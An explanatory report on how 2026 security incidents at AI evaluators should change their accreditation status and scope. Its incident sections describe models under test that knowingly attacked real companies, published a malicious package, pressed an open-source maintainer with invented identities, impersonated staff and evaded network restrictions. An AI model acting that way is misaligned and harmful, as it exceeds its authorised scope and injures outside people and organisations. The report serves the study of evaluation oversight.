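# How security incidents at third-party AI evaluators should change their accreditation status and scope

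## What accreditation, scope and access mean for an AI evaluator

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model, or checks claims about its safety, and is separate from the company that built the model (the developer). Developers test their own models extensively, but a company that wants to release a product is poorly placed to be its only judge. A small field of evaluators has developed to assess the most capable ("frontier") models. METR measures how well models carry out long software tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Governments also have evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

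Third-party AI evaluators hold things worth stealing as part of their work. When an evaluator suffers a breach, leaks something or loses control of a test, someone has to decide whether to keep relying on it, and for which work. Incidents at METR, Irregular and AISI made this a practical question in 2026. There is little settled practice to draw on, and no frontier-model evaluator is known to have lost a formal accreditation after an incident, so recommendations have to rest on argument and on precedents from other fields.

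### An ordinary engagement

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a fair example of how an evaluation runs. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve the public write-up. OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, which lets an evaluator send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers. METR could query the final version of the model and a "railfree" version that lacked the usual guardrails. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for outside assessors and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR exercise. METR tested the model on its own suite of software tasks and published the results with OpenAI's approval.

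Terms differ from one engagement to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR says it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control over it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the usual contracts as bespoke and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public rarely see. An accreditor may therefore have to ask whether a given contract obliges the evaluator to report a breach, and how quickly.

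### What the evaluator holds

In most engagements, an evaluator can use the model but never has a copy of it. Its credentials are the most urgent asset to protect, because anyone with a working API key or account token can query the model as though they were the evaluator. How serious this is depends on the model. Evaluators often need versions with the safeguards off, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous question reveals little about what it could do if the refusals failed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. Someone who stole the evaluator's key could use it the same way.

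Test tasks and answers are also kept secret because developers may train on them once they are public, deliberately or by accident, and a high score afterwards proves little. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's inputs and outputs without its consent. They also suggest that evaluators plant canary data, which is distinctive text added to the test set. If a model later reproduces that text, it is a sign that the model trained on the set. In biology, the tasks and answer keys may contain information too dangerous to publish.

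Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts, the records of what testers asked and what the model answered, could reveal facts about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The developer's confidential documents carry similar risks. These include system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), internal test results, safety filter designs and lists of known vulnerabilities. The employees of an evaluator that works for several developers also remember what they learn, and no one can revoke that kind of access. Charnock and colleagues note that this knowledge can pass unintentionally from one company to another.

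A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of a model, credential, test task or piece of evidence. A near miss is a failure that could have caused a leak but, on the evidence, did not. In a containment failure, the model under evaluation acts on systems outside the intended test environment, which can happen without a leak. A stolen access key mostly endangers the developer and the public, whereas leaked tasks harm everyone who relies on the scores, including people who relied on them before the leak was discovered. Finding those people requires a look-back review, a search of earlier evaluations for the same failure or its effects.

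### Accreditation, status and scope

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment confirming that an organisation can carry out testing, inspection or certification competently, impartially and consistently. UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants accreditation in the UK. For AI evaluators, accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body, the accreditor, that an evaluator is competent and trustworthy for stated work. Recognition is broader and covers any decision to rely on an evaluator, whether through accreditation, designation under a law, or a developer's choice to hire one.

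The wider word is necessary because accreditation for frontier-model evaluators is still mostly a plan. In September 2025 the UK government judged that the market was not yet mature enough to benefit from accrediting AI assurance firms, partly because the technical standards for such a scheme were few and narrow. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. These bodies examine a company's management procedures, so their accreditation is no evidence that they can find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.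 Until a similar scheme exists, much of the recognition evaluators have will consist of developers' decisions to work with them.

An accreditation has a status and a scope. Its status is in force, in force with conditions, suspended or withdrawn. Its scope is the tests, models, access and data it covers. For example, an evaluator might be accredited to run cybersecurity tests on released models, but not to run biological tests or do any work on unreleased models.

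After an incident, an accreditor can change an evaluator's accreditation status or its scope. Reducing the scope removes some activities from the accreditation and leaves the rest in force. Suspension temporarily removes all or part of the accreditation, and the evaluator can regain it. Withdrawal ends the accreditation, so the evaluator must apply again. Treating status and scope separately lets the accreditor match its response to the fault. Careless storage of biology transcripts is strong evidence against trusting an evaluator with more of them, but rather weak evidence about its cybersecurity tests, at least if those run on separate systems. A false statement to the accreditor about the same transcripts would cast doubt on the whole accreditation, because every part of it depends on the evaluator's honesty.

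### Access is a separate matter

Access is the practical ability to use a developer's models and data. The developer controls it, so accreditation decisions do not themselves grant or remove it. OpenAI, for example, could have disabled METR's keys to GPT-5.6 Sol without consulting anyone.

An evaluator can therefore have accreditation without access, or access without accreditation. A developer that hears of a breach may disable the evaluator's keys the same day, before anyone has established fault. The evaluator stays accredited during this access pause and may keep working for other developers, since each has its own contract and keys. Lost access also doesn't prove wrongdoing. The contract may have ended, or relations with the developer may have worsened. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

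The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. An accreditor may suspend an evaluator that still has working access keys and last month's transcripts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the term "access persistence" for access that stays live after the authorised period and that an adversary then exploits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their paper for the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), recommends credentials that expire automatically, checklists for the end of an engagement, and searches for dormant evaluation accounts. Developers and evaluators carry out these steps, so a suspension will trigger them only if a contract or an accreditation rule requires it. Brundage and colleagues argue that access agreements should define the conditions for restricting or revoking access.

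Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining this depth with the amount of information and time an evaluator receives.

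| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time for testing | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, including versions with safeguards off; read the chain of thought | Minimal, such as the system prompt and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train it on custom data; see the probabilities behind its outputs and the responses of its safety filters | Substantial, such as a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
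| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and alter its internal states; test its safety filters directly | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The access levels in the table are only partly a scale of danger. Deeper access gives a thief more ways to copy or reverse-engineer a model, but versions with safeguards off sit at AL1. Everything METR could do with GPT-5.6 Sol, including the railfree version, counts as black-box access on this scheme. An accreditor that defined scope by level alone would put a key to an unguarded model in the lowest tier, which is a good reason to list such models separately. Deep access can also be safer than its level suggests, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, white-box work through an API or on the developer's premises can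 leave the model's parameters with the developer. When they wrote in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels and then go into finer detail. Their Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, grew out of three workshops and individual consultations, with 39 experts taking part in all. Its rows are eight kinds of access, among them querying a model, reading its internals, altering them, and using the computers on which it runs. Its columns are eight security risks:

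- model theft
- reconstruction of the developer's methods
- manipulation of the model
- bypass of its safeguards
- weaponisation
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access persistence

Most cells rate a kind of access high, medium or low by how much it contributes to a risk. High means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means it meaningfully amplifies or facilitates the threat without being the primary mechanism. Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. Read access to a model's internals, for example, rates high for model theft, because someone who can read the model's parameters may be able to copy them. Querying the model rates low for accidental exposure, the risk that an evaluator unintentionally discloses a weakness in the model's safety.

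These ratings are expert judgements informed by research and public incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to reclassification in context, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, a developer with an interest in how much access outsiders receive, supported the work. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's, but the ratings should still be read with that interest in mind.

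The matrix is more useful to an accreditor for setting controls before an engagement than for judging an incident afterwards. It deals with human attack and human error and largely leaves aside a model's own misbehaviour, so a containment failure has no obvious place in it. It also has no column for the loss of a test's value once its tasks are public. The general pattern can also mislead, because Hurel and colleagues count evaluation data and results among the least risky kinds of access overall but rate them high for accidental exposure.

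### Why the right response is hard to find

There are clear reasons to respond severely to a security incident. A stolen key to a model without safeguards is dangerous for as long as it works, and in the first days nobody may know how far an intruder got. Leniency could also hurt evaluators as a group. Hurel and colleagues report that developers already restrict access because of security concerns, and an unpunished leak would give them another reason to do so.

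Responding too severely to a security incident can also lead to missed dangers. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that identified safety problems which developers then addressed before release. Charnock and colleagues argue that more limited access produces more false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Short testing periods add to this risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. On that schedule, a ten-day suspension could mean that a model reaches the public without the suspended evaluator's tests. A substitute may be hard to find, since Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of audit providers among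 the field's most urgent challenges.

Harsh penalties may also discourage reporting. An evaluator is often the only party that knows about its own near miss, and it has little reason to report one if it would lose its accreditation as a result. Brundage and colleagues draw on aviation and other safety-critical industries for the lesson that near misses are often early warnings of later failures, and that honest reporting requires protection from retaliation.

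Finally, the developer being evaluated also controls the evaluator's access. A breach gives the developer a sound reason to cut that access, but the developer could also use it as an excuse to shut out an evaluator whose findings were unwelcome. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason was the real one. This is probably the best argument for letting an accreditor that doesn't sell models decide status and scope, although the accreditor would need evidence that the developer and the evaluator hold under confidentiality agreements with each other.

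## Security incidents at AI evaluators in 2026

Nearly everything publicly known about the 2026 incidents comes from the evaluators and developers involved. Journalists revealed a few facts that the companies had not volunteered. Outsiders can check much more in some accounts than in others.

Four evaluators had security incidents. Outsiders attacked METR's own systems. At Irregular, AISI and the small evaluation firm Trajectory Labs, models under test acted against outside organisations.

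### METR's stolen key and exposed database

On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of its two incidents. METR sorts the data it holds into four categories of increasing sensitivity and assesses both incidents by which categories an outsider reached or could have reached.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | None |
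| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models and public information | API keys for public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden chain of thought | API keys for non-public models, for hidden chain of thought, or for models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Developers' intellectual property and business information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

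METR's researchers can work fairly freely with categories 1 and 2, but information barriers limit which employees can see categories 3 and 4. A publicly released model can also fall into category 3 if METR has a version with the safeguards off or if a government restricts access to the model. A key to the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore belong in category 3. METR describes the scheme as simplified, and it has no obvious category for secret test tasks, so an accreditor that borrowed the scheme would need to add one.

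The March theft started on a personal cloud server rented by a researcher who had no access to categories 3 or 4. The researcher was running AI agents on the server and had stored a key to METR's account for public models there. The researcher meant the server to be reachable from the internet, but only through a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded" (an AI system wrote the code from plain-language instructions), and a flaw in it disabled the login without warning. The server was exposed for several days. An attacker found it, took the key, and used METR's account for about three weeks.

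In that time the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The direct harm was small because the developer had given METR the credits for free and the key gave access only to models that were already public.

METR itself eventually noticed the theft. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and odd error messages, because large tests of unreleased models produce both. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer rejected for exceeding its limits. METR also paid nothing for the credits, so it received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and keys of this kind had no spending limit. These reasons are believable, but any evaluator with generous free access is likely to have the same blind spots, which could hide the misuse of a more sensitive key just as well.

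After tracing the theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, copied the server for forensic examination, replaced every credential on it and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultant, checked the findings and ran its own search for further intrusions. Its confirmation is useful but not fully independent, because it works for METR. METR concluded that the attacker had compromised only the one key. It then tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could. METR has not identified the attacker or said what they used the models for.

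The May incident was potentially more serious. Early that month, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials.

Over the same period, two mistakes by METR left sensitive data accessible to outsiders. The query function on its public transcript website had a bug that an outsider could have exploited to read unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held nothing above category 2, but METR had accidentally included some category 3 outputs. METR took the function offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It learned of the bug when an independent security researcher reported it privately, then took the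 function down again and paid the researcher a bounty.

The attackers had probed the query function in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find and exploit the bug, identify the right files and download them without causing any error messages. METR considers this highly unlikely. The argument is good, but it depends on the quality of METR's records. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier logs had gaps, and it is unclear whether those gaps affected this database. METR has also not said how long the bug was exploitable or whose models produced the sensitive outputs.

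METR also temporarily shut down nearly all its public services, and now keeps public applications on infrastructure separate from its internal systems. It has hired a security lead and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is an auditor's opinion on the design of an organisation's security controls at a given date. However, this certification offers little protection against a key on a researcher's personal server.

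METR's largest partners don't seem to have lost confidence in it over the disclosure. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would receive deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Irregular's open test environment

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company that builds simulated networks on which AI models attempt cyberattacks. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides secret information on a machine in the simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these tests, so the isolation of the test environment is the main protection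 for everyone outside the test.

That isolation failed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* in November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, similarly blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so the time pressure is plausible.

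Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs formed three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
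- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

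Nobody noticed the incidents at the time, and the earliest, from a run in April, went undiscovered for roughly three months. Anthropic began its search and stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OpenAI incident did not involve Irregular. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

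In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That incident dated from January 2026, so the delay was longer than it had first appeared. Anthropic now counts seven runs in four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Because the first search missed an incident despite being large and careful, an evaluator's or developer's first count should be treated as provisional.

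Other developers had also been affected. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Meta confirmed a similar breach in early August.

Google's case became public on 18 September, when the company confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model had stopped before doing further damage, and that the company had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI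 model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google discovered the incident at the end of July, about two months after it happened, which suggests that the checks worked less well than Google claimed. Google also says that it notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It gives neither the number of simulations nor the number of incidents, so readers can't work out a total from the rate. It also traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and argues that the cases were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A common fault in the internet controls could explain all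 of them even if the scenarios differed.

Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or that their data leaked. Its customers are the AI developers, so the statement doesn't cover the outside companies whose credentials and data the models obtained. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, thought the statement was probably true but potentially misleading. He also said Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes, and contained nothing that an outside reader could prove false. The article's criticism that Irregular did not state whether affected third parties had been notified seems too harsh, because the post does state this, though without naming or counting them.

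The Google case adds to these doubts. In early August, a journalist asked Irregular whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson declined to go into details because the investigation was continuing. Irregular later said that it had informed all affected developers in late July, so it had already told Google about the May test when the journalist asked. In its post-mortem, Irregular then claimed to be publishing after public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made none. Confidentiality may well explain the silence, and Irregular said that it was respecting its customers' disclosure processes. An accreditor relying on public statements would still have been unaware of Google's case for about seven weeks.

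Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do in its tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. An unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said the company had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process. Lahav later called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took a day, but the failure had gone unnoticed since at least January.

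Irregular and Anthropic share responsibility for the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the internet connections before the tests, monitored the logs during them, or read the transcripts more thoroughly. The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

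Several facts remain unsettled, including the total number of incidents and exactly how the isolation controls came to be wrong. Irregular said its audit was unfinished. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR will have access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The investigation should produce a better account of Anthropic's cases, but not necessarily of those at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

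### AISI's cyber range

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions close to those of a human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

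The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI says the task prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but AISI had not specified how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible without going out of scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents with correct instructions sometimes went out of scope too.

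The evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions were not independent, since most of them came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

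In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to deceive other real people, and one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. AISI identified no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also says that several cases came close to a worse outcome, and that human vigilance prevented it rather than any technical barrier.

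AISI detected the problem itself, much sooner than anyone had at Irregular. The activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had nothing in place to monitor the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have stopped the agents days earlier. OpenAI says that AISI told it on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity.

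AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models and worked with GitHub, which the agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer controls on internet access. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

AISI was reporting on itself, but its account is much easier to check than Irregular's because it includes the models' names, the number of actions and the times. AISI acknowledges that it can't say with confidence when the agents reasoned as though their targets were real, or how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. It intends METR to carry out an independent review, but the two organisations were still discussing its scope when AISI published its findings.

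### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October a similar failure at Trajectory Labs affected Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

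Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would misbehave when given an impossible task. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, Trajectory Labs asked the agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The model's API safeguards were on, unlike in the tests at Irregular and AISI. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and confidential evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had set up.

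Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy and reached the live site again, despite network restrictions meant to prevent it. This second failure is harder to excuse than the first, because Trajectory Labs now knew what its agents were likely to try. From 26 October, it ran further tests that reached the live site with Epoch AI's agreement.

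GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. The company has admitted several failings, including running the experiments without consent. According to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), it also disclosed that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely notes that no regulator required either organisation to publish its report. Epoch AI has proposed minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

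One basic fact is still unconfirmed. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this independently.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, the company reportedly hit by a large data theft, recruits specialists and handles data for AI developers but is not an evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ got into its systems after an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. The group allegedly took around 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about job candidates. Some developers are reportedly reconsidering their contracts with Mercor as a result.

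Tom's Hardware also connects the breach to unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. It reports that knowledge from the stolen data helped outsiders reach the model. If so, this was the kind of leak that developers fear from outside access, but it isn't evidence about evaluators' security. It does show that a supplier can hold material as sensitive as an evaluator's, so an accreditor that checked only an evaluator's own systems could miss the same weakness in the companies that the evaluator hires.

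### Leaks, near misses and containment failures

METR calls both of its incidents near misses, but the March theft was a leak, because an outsider obtained and used a credential. The leak was minor because the credential gave access to little. The May incident was a near miss, as long as METR's conclusion about its logs holds.

AISI says that no model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off machines on which the agents ran, and nothing contradicts this. Containment still failed, because the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated networks and acted well beyond them. A model can leave the intended test environment through a connection that the evaluator itself opened.

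Containment failures can also lead to leaks. At Irregular, they exposed the credentials and data of outside companies, although the AI developers lost nothing. At Trajectory Labs, the agents were looking for another organisation's confidential evaluation logs, and finding them would have damaged a test that many developers use. However, no outsider is known to have obtained an unreleased model, a category 3 or 4 credential, or a set of secret test tasks in any of the incidents at evaluators.

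| Type | Case | What was taken, reachable or attacked | Who noticed, and when | Main point still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | METR, March | A key to public models; about $600,000 of free credits used | METR, after about three weeks of misuse | Who took the key, and what they used it for |
| Leak, not at an evaluator | Mercor | Candidates' personal information; allegedly about 4 terabytes in all | Not established | The amount taken, and its exact part in the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos |
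| Near miss | METR, May | Some category 3 model outputs within reach | An independent security researcher; length of exposure not public | Whether the logs were complete enough to rule out access |
| Containment failure | Irregular, January onwards | Real companies' systems, in tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | Anthropic, in July and August, up to seven months later | The total number of incidents |
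| Containment failure | AISI, July | Real people and organisations; 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI, after about three days | Whether the agents' reasoning treated their targets as real |
| Containment failure | Trajectory Labs, October | Epoch AI's live website; no private data accessed | Epoch AI the same day; Trajectory Labs by the next morning | Which model was involved |

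## What existing rules let an accreditor do

As far as is publicly known, none of the four evaluators in the 2026 incidents held an accreditation for testing frontier models, so accreditors had none to suspend. Any change to the evaluators' recognition was up to the developers that worked with them and, in AISI's case, the UK government.

Two sets of rules deal directly with frontier-model evaluators: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two California laws from September 2026. Neither set yet gives a public body a power it can use to suspend an evaluator. Stronger powers exist over laboratories, product certifiers and security testers, and an accreditor for AI evaluators could adopt similar ones.

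### General accreditation

Clause 7.11 of ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, requires an accreditor to have documented procedures and criteria for suspending, withdrawing or reducing an accreditation. These apply when the accredited organisation no longer meets the requirements or breaks the accreditor's rules. The organisation can also ask for a suspension or reduction, which would suit an evaluator that wants to pause its biological tests while it repairs a storage system. If there is evidence of fraud, or the organisation deliberately gives false information or conceals information, the accreditor must start the withdrawal process.

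The standard doesn't set a penalty for any other kind of failure. If the same key were stolen, one accreditor could issue a warning and another a six-month suspension, and both would comply as long as they followed their own criteria. A scheme for AI evaluators would therefore need its own criteria, preferably written before the first incident.

Clause 7.9 also allows an accreditor to carry out an extraordinary assessment, outside the usual schedule, when a complaint or a change raises doubts about the organisation. Clause 7.13 requires a process for appeals. In the EU, similar powers have the force of law under Article 5 of Regulation 765/2008. A national accreditation body must act to restrict, suspend or withdraw an accreditation when the holder is no longer competent for an activity or has seriously breached its obligations, and member states must provide a way to appeal.

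The rules are weakest on how the accreditor learns of an incident. Under clause 4.2, the accreditation agreement must oblige the organisation to report significant changes without delay, including matters that could affect its ability to meet the requirements. A serious breach would often qualify. But an evaluator that had already replaced a stolen key and fixed the fault could argue that nothing significant had changed. The March theft at METR might well have gone unreported on that reading, and a near miss is even easier to leave out.

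ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, supplies many of the requirements that a laboratory could fail. Clause 4.2 makes the laboratory responsible, through legally enforceable commitments, for managing all the information it obtains or creates during its work. It must treat information about a customer as confidential unless the customer has published it or agreed to its release. The duty extends to contractors and anyone else acting for the laboratory, so a breach at a supplier like Mercor could count against the laboratory that hired it. Clause 7.11 requires protection of the laboratory's information systems against unauthorised access, tampering and loss. (The clause numbers coincide, but this is a different standard from the one for accreditors.)

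These clauses cover leaks much better than containment failures. Suppose a model under test breaks into an outside company, as happened at Irregular, but the developer's data stays safe and the test scores remain valid. The closest applicable rule is probably in clause 8.5, which requires a laboratory to consider risks in order to prevent or reduce undesired impacts and failures in its work. An accreditor could base a case on that clause, but an explicit rule protecting people outside the test would make the case much stronger.

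When work goes wrong, clause 7.10 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results, and to halt work, withhold reports or notify customers where necessary. The laboratory must also define who can authorise the work to resume. It does all this itself, and the accreditor checks that it was done properly.

The standard is general enough to cover AI testing, but for frontier models it is still only a template, because an accreditor would first have to decide what counts as competent testing of a dangerous capability.

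International bodies add little direct power. Global ACI, which took over the work of two older accreditation associations in 2026, runs a mutual recognition arrangement under which accreditors accept one another's accreditations after peer evaluation. Its members are accreditors and other organisations with an interest in accreditation. It could question whether an accreditor is doing its job, but it doesn't accredit laboratories, so it couldn't suspend METR or Irregular. The arrangement would still matter for evaluators that work across borders, because a suspension by the accreditor at home should also end reliance on that accreditation abroad.

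### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most complete procedure, though it covers a different group of organisations, called notified bodies. National authorities designate them to carry out the outside assessments that some high-risk AI systems need before they can go on sale in the EU. Article 36 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out how a designation can change.

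The national authority must investigate without delay when it has sufficient reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements of Article 31 or is failing in its obligations. It must tell the body what the objections are and let it respond. If the authority confirms the failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It then immediately informs the European Commission and the other member states. The notified body has 10 days to tell the AI providers concerned. Article 36 also covers certificates already issued, some of which can stay valid.

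Security is clearly among the possible grounds. Article 31(2) requires notified bodies to meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", and Article 31(7) requires them to have procedures for keeping what they learn confidential. A body with suitable protection can still suffer a theft, so a breach doesn't automatically violate either provision, and the authority would have to examine the body's protection as well as the breach.

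Article 45 requires a notified body to tell the authority about circumstances that affect the conditions of its designation. It sets no deadline in hours or days and does not mention security incidents. Article 36 provides no appeal, so a body that disagreed with a decision under that article would have to use national administrative law or the courts.

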